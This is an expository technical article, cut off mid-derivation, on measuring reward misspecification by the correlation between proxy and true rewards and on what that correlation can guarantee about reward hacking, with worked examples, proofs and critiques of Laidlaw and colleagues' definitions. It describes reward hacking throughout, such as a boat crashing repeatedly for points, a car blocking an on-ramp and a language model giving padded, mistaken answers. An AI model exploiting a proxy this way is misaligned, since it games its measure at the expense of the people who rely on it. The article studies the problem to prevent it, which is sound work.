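# Correlation between proxy and true rewards as a measure of reward misspecification, and its limits for predicting reward hacking

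## Proxy rewards, true rewards and what a correlation between them measures

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. A reward function scores the system's behaviour, and training adjusts the system to increase the score. The reward function should express what the designers want, but it seldom does so completely. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward function would have to account for arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and other factors. Many of these are hard to measure, and all of them need weights. The *true reward* is the function that scores behaviour by what the designers want. They usually have no access to it during training, so they train the system on a different function, the *proxy reward*.

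A system can score well on the proxy while doing badly by the true reward, which is roughly what people mean by reward hacking. To measure in advance how good a proxy is, Laidlaw and colleagues propose using the correlation between the two rewards over the behaviour of a policy not yet optimised for the proxy.

Designers write some proxies by hand. In a traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues study, a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed, which is a sensible choice because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes in ordinary human driving. Designers train other proxies, called *reward models*, to predict human or AI judgements of a system's outputs. Both kinds of proxy look right for the behaviour that people had in mind when they made them.

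### Policies, return and the occupancy measure

At each time step $t$ the system is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$, which leads, perhaps with some randomness, to the next state. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every pair of state and action, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *return* of a policy is its expected discounted total, rescaled by $1-\gamma$:

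$$J(\pi,R)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The rescaling turns the total into a weighted average. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first step has weight 0.1, the second 0.09, the third 0.081, and all the weights sum to 1.

Instead of adding up rewards step by step, one can ask how much of this weight each state-action pair receives. The answer is the policy's *occupancy measure*, the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits, with later steps discounted:

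$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

The return is then simply the average reward under that distribution:

$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Training changes how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, but not the rewards attached to them. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) builds on the same fact, that return is a linear function of the occupancy measure for any reward function. True and proxy return therefore average different rewards using the same occupancy measure as weights.

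### The correlation

Measuring a correlation between proxy and true rewards requires choosing a policy whose behaviour supplies the cases. Laidlaw and colleagues call this the *base policy*. Later papers that adopt their measure, such as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) and Liu, Sun and Zheng's *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), call it the *reference policy*, which is the clearer name.

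The measure itself is the ordinary Pearson correlation. Take a state-action pair and note how many standard deviations its proxy reward lies above or below the proxy's average. Do the same for its true reward, and multiply the two numbers. The product is positive when both rewards are above average or both below, and negative when they disagree. The correlation $r$ is the average of these products over the reference policy's occupancy measure. Writing $\tilde R$ for the proxy reward, $R$ for the true reward and $\sigma$ for a standard deviation under the reference policy:

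$$r=\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\cdot\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_{R}}$$

The correlation between proxy and true rewards ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, every case that arises under the reference policy falls on a rising straight line when one reward is plotted against the other, and at 0 the two rewards have no linear relation.

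A small example makes this concrete. There is one state and one decision, so the occupancy measure is just the probability of each action.

| Action | Frequency under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 49% | −1 | −1 |
| C | 1% | −5 | 3 |

The proxy is exactly right about A and B but badly wrong about C. Under the reference policy, the true reward has a mean of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 1.11, and the proxy reward has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 1.04. Their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means, is 0.84. Hence $r = 0.84/(1.11\times1.04) = 0.73$, which would count as a strong correlation in many fields.

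Adding a constant to the proxy, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change $r$. This is appropriate because neither change affects how the proxy ranks policies. However, $r$ also doesn't measure how much true reward is at stake. If every true reward in the table were multiplied by a thousand, the correlation would still be 0.73, but choosing C once would lose 5,000 units of true reward instead of 5.

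The correlation also weights each action by how often the reference policy takes it. A and B contribute 0.50 and 0.49 to the covariance, and C subtracts only 0.15, even though it is the only action where the proxy fails. In practice, the estimated correlation can be even higher, because designers compute $r$ from a sample. Someone who watched the reference policy take 50 actions would have a 60% chance of never seeing C, and would then almost certainly compute a correlation of exactly 1.

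Finally, $r$ depends on how often the reference policy chooses each action. If it chose the same three actions equally often, the correlation would be −0.65, even though the rewards would be unchanged. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which studies a goal and an imperfect measure of it in general terms, also starts by choosing a probability distribution over the options. It proves that the correlation can fall to zero or turn negative among the options that score highest on the measure. The table contains an extreme case of this, because the correlation is −1 when B, the action with the lowest proxy reward, is excluded.

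As Liu and colleagues observe, $r$ would stay the same even if the true reward were arbitrarily bad in states the reference policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this looseness an advantage of their measure, because the proxy and true rewards differ enormously in some states in realistic cases of reward hacking, and a stricter standard would exclude nearly every proxy that people use. That seems right for describing proxies, but it also means that a high correlation doesn't rule out disaster in states the reference policy doesn't visit.

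### What optimisation does to the example

If training maximises the proxy, the resulting policy always chooses C, because C has the highest proxy reward. Average proxy reward rises from 0.04 to 3, while average true reward falls from −0.04 to −5, the lowest value available. Always choosing A would have made both averages 1.

Training normally reaches "always C" gradually. Suppose optimisation of strength $\beta$ multiplies each action's reference probability by $e^{\beta\tilde R}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. At $\beta=0$ the result is the reference policy, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches "always C".

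| Strength $\beta$ | Share of C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Correlation under this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 12% | 1.02 | 0.10 | −0.52 |
| 2 | 52% | 2.02 | −2.12 | −0.97 |
| no limit | 100% | 3 | −5 | undefined |

At first the policy mostly replaces B with A, and both rewards improve. It then shifts to C until it chooses only C. At that point neither reward varies, so the correlation in the last column is undefined.

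The true reward peaks about where the correlation reaches zero, because the derivative of the average true reward with respect to $\beta$ is exactly the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy. A positive $r$ at the start therefore means that the first small step of this kind of optimisation raises the average true reward. But the covariance changes as the policy changes, and the starting value of 0.73 does not determine how far optimisation can go before the covariance turns negative.

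"How far" needs a unit. Two measures of the distance between a policy and the reference policy recur in work on reward hacking. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average squared relative change in visit frequencies, where the average is over the reference policy's behaviour:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}-1\right)^2$$

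The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average log-ratio of the two distributions, this time over the new policy's behaviour:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\ln\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}$$

Both divergences are zero when the two distributions are the same, and infinite when the new policy does something that the reference policy never does. "Always A" doubles the frequency of a common action and has a chi-squared divergence of 1, while "Always C" makes a rare action a hundred times as frequent and has a chi-squared divergence of 99. The KL divergences are much closer together, at 0.69 and 4.6, because KL grows with the logarithm of the frequency ratio and chi-squared with the ratio itself. Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the starting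 model. In this example, such a penalty produces the policies in the table above, each of which maximises the average proxy reward minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence.

### Goodhart's law

The idea that a good indicator becomes unreliable under pressure comes from monetary economics. The British economist Charles Goodhart presented it at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the next year. His paper, which he reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), discussed Britain's troubled experience with a new approach to monetary control. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He later recalled, in a piece that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that central banks had tended to target whichever monetary aggregate had so far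 tracked national income most steadily, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates they had picked. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities.

Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the law with exams. Marks normally correlate with what a student knows, until the incentive to score well is strong enough to make cheating worthwhile. Like action C, cheating is rare in the population where the correlation would have been measured, but becomes attractive once only marks count. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, uses the name *extremal Goodhart* for failures like this, in which optimisation goes beyond the range where the correlation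 held and reaches cases that behave very differently. It treats them as harder to anticipate than the milder loss that comes from optimising any proxy that is imperfectly correlated with the goal.

The law is an adage, though, and gives no quantities. It does not distinguish a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 from one with 0.2, or a policy that has barely changed from one that no longer does anything the reference policy did. Designers can estimate $r$ before training if they can have people score a sample of ordinary behaviour, but they need to know how much they can infer from it about the true reward of the trained policy.

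## The definition of reward hacking through correlated proxies

We need a definition of reward hacking before we can infer anything about it from $r$. Informally, reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on the proxy and badly by the true reward. This description is enough for obvious cases, such as the boat-racing game in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025), where the trained boat collects points by repeatedly crashing into a wall instead of finishing its laps. But this description doesn't specify which rewards count as proxies or how bad the result has to be.

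### Two requirements

Suppose someone trains a system to maximize the negative of the true reward. The true reward falls as far as it can, but calling this reward hacking would be odd, because the negative of the true reward was never a reasonable proxy for it. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that a definition of reward hacking must separate reasonable proxies from rewards that were never a guide to the goal.

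They also want a definition to specify a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. If developers optimise a language model against a learned reward for too long, it eventually produces nonsense, which is clearly hacking. If it produced mediocre but passable answers, most people wouldn't call that hacking, even though a better policy was available.

They argue that earlier formal work did not meet these requirements. The notion of an "unhackable" proxy covers little more than rescaled copies of the true reward. Some work on robust reinforcement learning assumes that proxy and true rewards never differ by more than a fixed constant, which is false in many realistic cases. They found little literature on the threshold.

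### The two definitions

Laidlaw and colleagues use the reference policy to meet both requirements. Write $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ for the true and proxy rewards, each standardised under the reference policy. A proxy reward $\tilde R$ is an *r-correlated proxy* with respect to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ (their Definition 4.1) if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\tilde Z(s,a)\,Z(s,a)\big]=r>0$$

The definition uses the correlation from the previous section and requires it to be positive. The negative of the true reward has $r=-1$, so it does not meet this condition.

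Now suppose $\tilde R$ passes. *Reward hacking* occurs (Definition 4.2) when a policy $\pi$ optimised for $\tilde R$ earns less true reward than the reference policy:

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)$$

The proxy itself is *hackable* if this inequality holds for some policy that is optimal for the proxy:

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)\quad\text{for some}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\tilde R)$$

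Several policies may tie for the highest proxy reward. The word "some" in the definition means that one disastrous policy among them makes the proxy hackable, even if training happens to find a harmless one.

Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the result of optimising it completely, whereas a policy can be hacking or not hacking at any point in training. The proxy in the earlier three-action example is hackable because full optimisation leads to the harmful action C every time. But a policy optimised with strength $\beta=1$ still earns more true reward than the reference policy, so it isn't hacking. True reward starts to fall at about $\beta=0.6$ but drops below the reference policy's only at about $\beta=1.1$, when the policy already chooses C about 15% of the time. Definition 4.2 doesn't count the decline between those two strengths as hacking.

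### Why use the reference policy twice

The argument for measuring the correlation under a reference policy rests on how people create rewards. Designers who write a reward by hand usually imagine a range of behaviour and choose a function that tracks their goal within it. For a learned reward, people collect ratings or comparisons of behaviour from an existing policy, which is literally a reference policy.

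The reference policy also provides a natural threshold for reward hacking. If optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves, the designers might as well have kept the reference policy. This test is practical in language-model training because it requires no extra model; developers already have the one they started from.

The traffic simulator shows why the definition has to allow for extreme disagreement between the proxy and true rewards outside the reference policy's usual behaviour. An autonomous car trained for average speed learns to stop on the on-ramp, which blocks the cars behind it and lets the highway traffic flow freely. The blocked cars' commute times grow for as long as the car stays there, so the gap between the rewards has no fixed bound. Average speed still qualifies as a correlated proxy because human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp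 indefinitely.

### Learned rewards

For learned rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues back the argument with a short proof, their Lemma A.8. Suppose a learned reward's mean squared error, averaged over the reference policy's behaviour, is at most $\epsilon$ times the variance of the true reward. Then $r\ge 1-\epsilon$. To see why, expand the error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\tilde R)^2\big]=\sigma_R^2+\sigma_{\tilde R}^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\tilde R)+\big(\mathbb{E}[R]-\mathbb{E}[\tilde R]\big)^2\le\epsilon\,\sigma_R^2$$

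The squared difference of means can't be negative, so dropping it preserves the inequality. Rearranging gives

$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\tilde R)\ge(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma_R^2+\sigma_{\tilde R}^2\ge(1-\epsilon)\big(\sigma_R^2+\sigma_{\tilde R}^2\big)$$

Since $\sigma_R^2+\sigma_{\tilde R}^2$ is at least $2\sigma_R\sigma_{\tilde R}$, dividing both sides by $2\sigma_R\sigma_{\tilde R}$ gives the result.

The same expansion gives a slightly better bound. For a given positive $r$, the error is smallest when the means agree and $\sigma_{\tilde R}=r\sigma_R$, and it then equals $(1-r^2)\sigma_R^2$. So when $\epsilon$ is below 1, $r$ must be at least $\sqrt{1-\epsilon}$.

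In the three-action example, the proxy is wrong only about C, by 8 units, and the reference policy chooses C 1% of the time. The mean squared error is therefore 0.64, about 0.52 times the variance of the true reward. The lemma gives a lower bound of 0.48 on the correlation, the sharper bound gives 0.70, and the actual correlation is 0.73. A learned reward can therefore meet the lemma's condition and still be badly wrong about the action that optimisation will select.

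The lemma covers rewards fitted by least squares, but developers usually train language-model reward models on comparisons between pairs of responses. In the standard statistical model of such comparisons, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also uses, the probability that a person prefers one option depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If both responses always answer the same prompt, adding a different constant to the reward for each prompt doesn't change these probabilities. But large enough constants, unrelated to the true reward, would push $r$ towards zero across a mixture of prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues expect a learned reward to correlate with the true one whenever it generalises well to fresh data from the same policy. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the lemma for comparison data and needs checking there.

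### Any positive correlation counts

The condition $r>0$ is very weak. Unless a reward's correlation with the true reward is exactly zero, either that reward or its negative satisfies the condition. Suppose someone rewards a language model for each letter "e" it writes. If the reference policy's better answers tend to be a little longer, this reward is a correlated proxy, and optimising it produces a page of e's, which counts as reward hacking.

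Definition 4.1 excludes proxies that correlate negatively with the true reward, but it excludes few of the irrelevant ones. A minimum correlation such as 0.3 would be stricter, though it's hard to justify any particular number. Very small correlations are also hard to verify. The standard error of an estimated correlation near zero is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent samples, so distinguishing $r=0.01$ from zero with reasonable confidence takes roughly 40,000 samples.

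In practice, the value of $r$ matters more than its sign. Liu and colleagues note that proxies often come from rules of thumb or noisy data, which leaves the exact correlation uncertain, so their training method lets the user choose $r$. A low value guards against a wide range of possible true rewards, while users who trust the proxy can set a high one.

### The choice of reference policy

Both parts of the definition depend on the reference policy, so there are two ways that changing it can change whether something counts as reward hacking. Suppose a language model can give three kinds of answer to a question. A sound answer has a true reward of 4, but its proxy reward is only 2 because raters find it a bit short. An off-topic answer gets 0 on both. A padded answer looks thorough but contains mistakes, so its true reward is 1 and its proxy reward is 3. Whatever the reference policy, fully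 optimising the proxy leads the model to give only padded answers, for an average true reward of 1.

| Reference policy | Sound | Off-topic | Padded | Average true reward | $r$ | Verdict on "always padded" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 70% | 25% | 5% | 2.85 | 0.82 | Reward hacking |
| Weak | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.61 | No reward hacking |
| Wordy | 60% | 5% | 35% | 2.75 | −0.31 | Not a correlated proxy |

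The rewards and the final policy are the same in every row. The final policy is clearly worse than the skilled model but better than the weak one. With the wordy model as the reference, the true reward falls from 2.75 to 1, almost as much as with the skilled model, but the definition doesn't classify this as hacking. The wordy model seldom goes off topic, so most of the variation in its answers is between sound and padded ones, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

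The last row seems reasonable to me given the definition's purpose, because anyone who had sampled and scored the wordy model's answers would have seen that the proxy was bad. But a case that the definition doesn't count as reward hacking can still be harmful.

 

Researchers have considerable freedom in choosing the reference policy. For the traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues trained it to imitate a standard model of human driving. For an insulin-dosing simulator, they trained it to imitate a conventional controller that the simulator's designers had tuned. For a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, they trained a policy on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time, to leave room for improvement. These choices are sensible, but the last one shows that researchers can adjust the threshold for hacking. Without the random actions, the reference policy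 would have been close to optimal, and almost any imperfect policy trained on the proxy would have counted as hacking.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that doing worse than the reference policy need not be harmful, since the reference policy may be good. In the insulin example, a policy slightly worse than a well-tuned controller would still leave a patient with type 1 diabetes far better off than no insulin would. They propose setting the threshold for harm at the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent.

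They also object that a single threshold doesn't measure how severe the reward hacking is. In Laidlaw and colleagues' own pandemic simulator, for example, where a policy sets the level of lockdown, the reference policy's true reward was −12.26. Training on the proxy without any restraint produced a median true reward of −29.57, while training with one form of penalty for departing from the reference policy's choice of actions produced a median of −12.29. Both medians are below the reference policy's reward, so both count as reward hacking, even though the second is lower by less than the ordinary variation between training runs.

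Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and express a bad outcome as a fraction of the distance between the two points. In their grid-world illustration, the value without an agent is about 7.8 and the unrelated value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has lost half of the difference. They reject the best achievable value as a threshold because a policy can fall short of it and still be beneficial. They also reject the worst achievable value because it corresponds to a malicious agent rather than a misdirected one.

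Developers can compare the true reward with the reference policy's to judge whether optimising the proxy was worth doing, while everyone else can use the no-agent value to judge whether the result did harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calls a proxy misspecified if the proxy's optimal policy earns less true reward than the best achievable. By that standard, the proxy for language-model answers is misspecified in every row of the table, because sound answers would have earned 4. The standard is useful in the setting the paper studies, where no high-performing reference policy exists and beating the available one would prove little. Even with a good reference policy, a system can exploit its proxy and stay above the threshold that policy sets.

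### Steps, trajectories and policies

Definition 4.1 takes the correlation over single state-action pairs. One could instead add up each reward over a whole trajectory, meaning one complete run of the system, and correlate the totals, or correlate the average returns of a collection of policies. These choices can give opposite answers.

A proxy reward can rank every policy correctly and still not be a correlated proxy under Definition 4.1. Suppose a robot either collects a parcel and then delivers it, or stays idle for two steps. The true reward is 1 for delivering, the proxy reward is 1 for collecting, and everything else earns 0. Because the robot delivers every parcel it collects, the proxy ranks all policies correctly, and the correlation over whole trajectories is 1. But the robot never earns both rewards at the same step. Under a reference policy that collects and delivers the parcel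 half the time, the correlation over steps is −0.33, ignoring discounting.

The example is related to *reward shaping*, which changes when a reward arrives without changing which policies are best. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) designed a distance between rewards to deal with this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Their method first converts both rewards to a standard form that removes the effect of shaping, then computes a Pearson correlation over single transitions (*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, 2022). Using whole episodes instead does not fully solve the problem. Gleave and colleagues found that a measure based on the correlation of episode returns wrongly treated some equivalent rewards as different, while their own method gave a distance of zero. Definition 4.1 does not correct for shaping.

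The error can also go the other way. Suppose a traffic controller chooses between two signal plans, and each day has a quiet half and a busy half:

| Plan | Quiet half: true, proxy | Busy half: true, proxy | Whole day: true, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 4 | −5, −6 | 0, −2 |
| Y | 4, 5 | −6, −5 | −2, 0 |

If the reference policy uses each plan on half the days, the correlation over half-days is 0.98, because both rewards are high in quiet periods and low in busy ones. Over whole days it is −1. The controller can choose only the plan, not how busy the roads are, and plan Y has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward. Optimising the proxy therefore means using plan Y every day, which gives a lower true reward than the reference policy.

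Measuring the correlation over whole trajectories wouldn't always expose the problem. If quiet and busy periods fell on separate days, with one trajectory per day, this correlation would also be 0.98. Only a comparison of average returns across policies would show that policies with higher proxy returns have lower true returns. That comparison requires choosing a set of policies and running them all, whereas Definition 4.1 needs data from just one.

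For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues treat a whole response as one action, so each trajectory is a single step. They note that one can also treat each token, the word or word fragment that the model produces at each step, as a separate action. This would change the correlation greatly. Suppose every response is 100 tokens long, the rewards arrive at the last token, and two unrelated rewards each have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Over responses, their correlation is 0. Over tokens, again ignoring discounting, it is 0.99, because both rewards are zero at the first 99 tokens and about 10 at the last. Anyone who reports $r$ for a language model therefore needs to state whether it was computed over responses or tokens.

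### Before and after optimisation

The correlation $r$ depends only on the two rewards, the reference policy and the unit, so it is defined without any training on the proxy. But reward hacking results from such training, and whether it occurs depends on which policy the training produces.

The two definitions do not imply that a lower $r$ brings more hacking. Full optimisation led to hacking when the reference was the skilled language model, with a correlation of 0.82, but not when it was the weak one, with a correlation of 0.61. If $r$ is zero or negative, the reward no longer counts as a proxy, so optimising it cannot be hacking in this sense, however much damage it does. A claim that better-correlated proxies are safer therefore needs support from a theorem or an experiment, and it must account for how far training moves the policy from the reference policy.

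## What a given correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward of any policy that keeps to the reference policy's range of behaviour, however someone arrived at that policy. The bound depends on $r$, on how much proxy reward the policy has gained, and on how far it has moved from the reference policy. Measure the gains in proxy and true reward in standard deviations under the reference policy, and the distance by the square root of the chi-squared divergence:

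$$x=\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}},\qquad y=\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R},\qquad c=\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

If $r>0$ and the policy never does anything that the reference policy never does, then Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues gives

$$y\;\ge\;\frac{x-c\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}$$

Designers can estimate $x$ and $c$ without the true reward, so if they know $r$, they can compute the bound before anyone has scored the new policy's behaviour.

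### The proof

The standardised rewards $Z$ (true) and $\tilde Z$ (proxy) both average zero over the reference policy's behaviour, so their averages over the new policy's behaviour are simply the gains $y$ and $x$. Now take the combination $\tilde Z-rZ$, which is what remains of the proxy after removing the part that the true reward predicts linearly. It averages $x-ry$ under the new policy and zero under the reference policy. Subtracting that zero writes $x-ry$ as a sum over the change in visit frequencies:

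$$x-ry=\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\big(\tilde Z-rZ\big)$$

Next, multiply and divide each term by $\sqrt{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the sum of products of two lists of numbers is at most the product of the lists' lengths:

$$x-ry\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(\tilde Z-rZ\big)^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})^2}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}}$$

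The first root is the standard deviation of $\tilde Z-rZ$ under the reference policy, and the second is $c$. Both standardised rewards have variance 1 and their covariance is $r$, so $\tilde Z-rZ$ has variance $1+r^2-2r\cdot r=1-r^2$. So $x-ry\le c\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and solving for $y$ gives the theorem.

$1-r^2$ is the share of the proxy's variance that has no linear relation to the true reward. In the worst case, optimisation increases only that part of the proxy. A policy at distance $c$ can gain at most $c\sqrt{1-r^2}$ in proxy reward this way, so any larger gain must come partly from the true reward.

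It follows that if the reference policy is within $\epsilon$ standard deviations of the best achievable true reward, the new policy is within $\epsilon$ minus the bound. The theorem also holds with visits to states in place of visits to state-action pairs if both rewards depend only on the state. The policy is then not penalized for choosing different actions that lead to the same states equally often.

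### Three directions and two angles

The theorem can be read geometrically. The relative change in visit frequencies, $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}-1$, is a vector with one coordinate per state-action pair. If we weight each coordinate by $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ when computing lengths and angles, this vector has length $c$, the standardised rewards have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between the two rewards is $r$.

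The ratio $x/c$ is also the cosine of the angle between the policy change and the proxy. It equals the correlation between the extra visits to each state-action pair and that pair's proxy reward. Likewise, $y/c$ is the correlation between the extra visits and the true reward. The policy therefore improves on the reference exactly when the angle between the policy change and the true reward is less than 90 degrees.

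Towsley, Pakianathan and Douglass (2011) define the "correlation angle" as the angle whose cosine is the correlation, and show that it obeys the triangle inequality. The angle from the policy change to the true reward is therefore at most the angle from the change to the proxy plus the angle from the proxy to the true reward. If those two sum to less than 90 degrees, the true reward must rise. In symbols, the condition is

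$$x>c\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

which is exactly when the bound in Theorem 5.1 is positive. A LessWrong post, *When is correlation transitive*, uses the same inequality to answer a more general question. If one variable correlates positively with a second and the second with a third, the first and third can still correlate negatively, but not if the two angles sum to less than 90 degrees. Equivalently, the squares of the two known correlations must sum to more than 1.

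In the three-action example, $r=0.73$, so the proxy and the true reward are 43 degrees apart. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only if the policy change lies within 47 degrees of the proxy. The middle rows of this table show the policies that a KL penalty produces at different optimisation strengths $\beta$.

| Policy | $x$ | $c$ | Sum of the two angles | Guaranteed $y$ | Actual $y$ |
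|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.92 | 1.00 | 66° | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| $\beta=0.6$ | 0.60 | 0.64 | 64° | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.95 | 1.25 | 84° | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| $\beta=2$ | 1.90 | 5.12 | 111° | −2.20 | −1.87 |
| Always C | 2.85 | 9.95 | 117° | −5.45 | −4.46 |

"Always C" has by far the largest proxy gain but no guarantee. Its proxy gain is three times that of "always A", but it is ten times as far from the reference policy. The KL path starts in the direction of the proxy reward and then bends towards C. The bound reaches zero at about $\beta=1.1$, the same strength at which the true reward falls below the reference policy's. The theorem isn't always this sharp, as the row for "always A" shows.

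### Why dividing by r does not favour weak proxies

The factor $1/r$ in the theorem looks wrong at first, because it seems to promise larger gains from weaker proxies. But a smaller $r$ also increases the penalty, and that effect is always the stronger one. For a fixed policy, the derivative of the bound with respect to $r$ is

$$\frac{1}{r^2}\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}-x\right),$$

and this is positive for any policy that differs from the reference, because $x$ is $c$ times a cosine and so never exceeds $c$. For "always A", lowering $r$ from 0.73 to 0.5 while keeping $x$ and $c$ the same would reduce the guaranteed gain from 0.33 to 0.12.

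Lemma A.2 of Laidlaw and colleagues makes a related point about the most the theorem can ever guarantee. Setting $x$ to its maximum, $c$, gives

$$\text{guaranteed gain}\;\le\;\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\;c$$

| $r$ | Angle from proxy to true reward | $x/c$ must exceed | Largest guaranteed gain per unit of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 0.95 | 0.15 |

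The paper's text describes the bound as decreasing in $r$, but this must be a mistake, because the factor in its lemma increases with $r$.

A simple way to use a proxy with a language model is to draw $n$ responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy rewards of the responses are normally distributed, the theorem guarantees an improvement in true reward from two draws when $r$ is above 0.21, from four when it is above 0.42, from 16 when it is above 0.76, and from 100 only when it is above 0.93. These thresholds are for the worst case. If the two rewards were jointly normal, the true gain would be $r$ times the proxy gain for any number of draws, but $r$ alone does not imply that they are.

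The bound rises with $r$, so designers who are unsure of $r$ can safely use a low estimate, but a high one is dangerous. In the three-action example, a sample that misses C gives an estimate of 1. With that estimate, the formula would give a guaranteed gain of 2.85 standard deviations for "always C", which actually loses 4.46.

### The exact worst case

Theorem 5.1 is an inequality, so the worst true reward that is consistent with $r$ might be less bad than the bound. Liu and colleagues compute the worst case exactly. They fix the mean $M$ and standard deviation $V$ of the true reward under the reference policy and let $\mathcal R_r$ be the set of all rewards with that mean, that standard deviation and correlation $r$ with the proxy. They then look for the policy that does best against the worst reward in the set:

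$$\max_\pi\;\min_{R\in\mathcal R_r}\;J(\pi,R)$$

The obstacle is that the return averages over the new policy's behaviour while the constraints on $R$ average over the reference policy's. They remove it by weighting each reward by the frequency ratio $\ell=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which turns the return into an average over the reference policy's behaviour as well. With one Lagrange multiplier for each constraint ($\lambda_1$ for the correlation, $\lambda_2$ for the mean and $\lambda_3$ for the variance), the worst reward is

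$$R^*(s,a)=\frac{\ell(s,a)-\lambda_1\tilde Z(s,a)/V-\lambda_2}{2\lambda_3},\qquad\lambda_3<0$$

Because $\lambda_3$ is negative, $R^*$ is lowest where the new policy has increased its visits most, after adjusting for the proxy reward. Liu and colleagues use a geometric argument to show that this solution is a global minimum, which isn't guaranteed in general because the variance constraint makes the set of rewards non-convex. The mean and the correlation fix two coordinates of the reward, and the variance places the remaining coordinates on a sphere. A linear function on a sphere has one minimum, one maximum, and no other stationary points.

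The same picture gives a shorter derivation of the answer. Split the standardised true reward into a part along the proxy and a part at right angles to it, $Z=r\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,W$, where $W$ has length 1. Split the policy change in the same way. Its part along the proxy has length $x$, so by Pythagoras its sideways part has length $\sqrt{c^2-x^2}$. The true gain is then $rx$ plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the overlap of $W$ with the sideways part. The worst $W$ points directly against the sideways part, which gives

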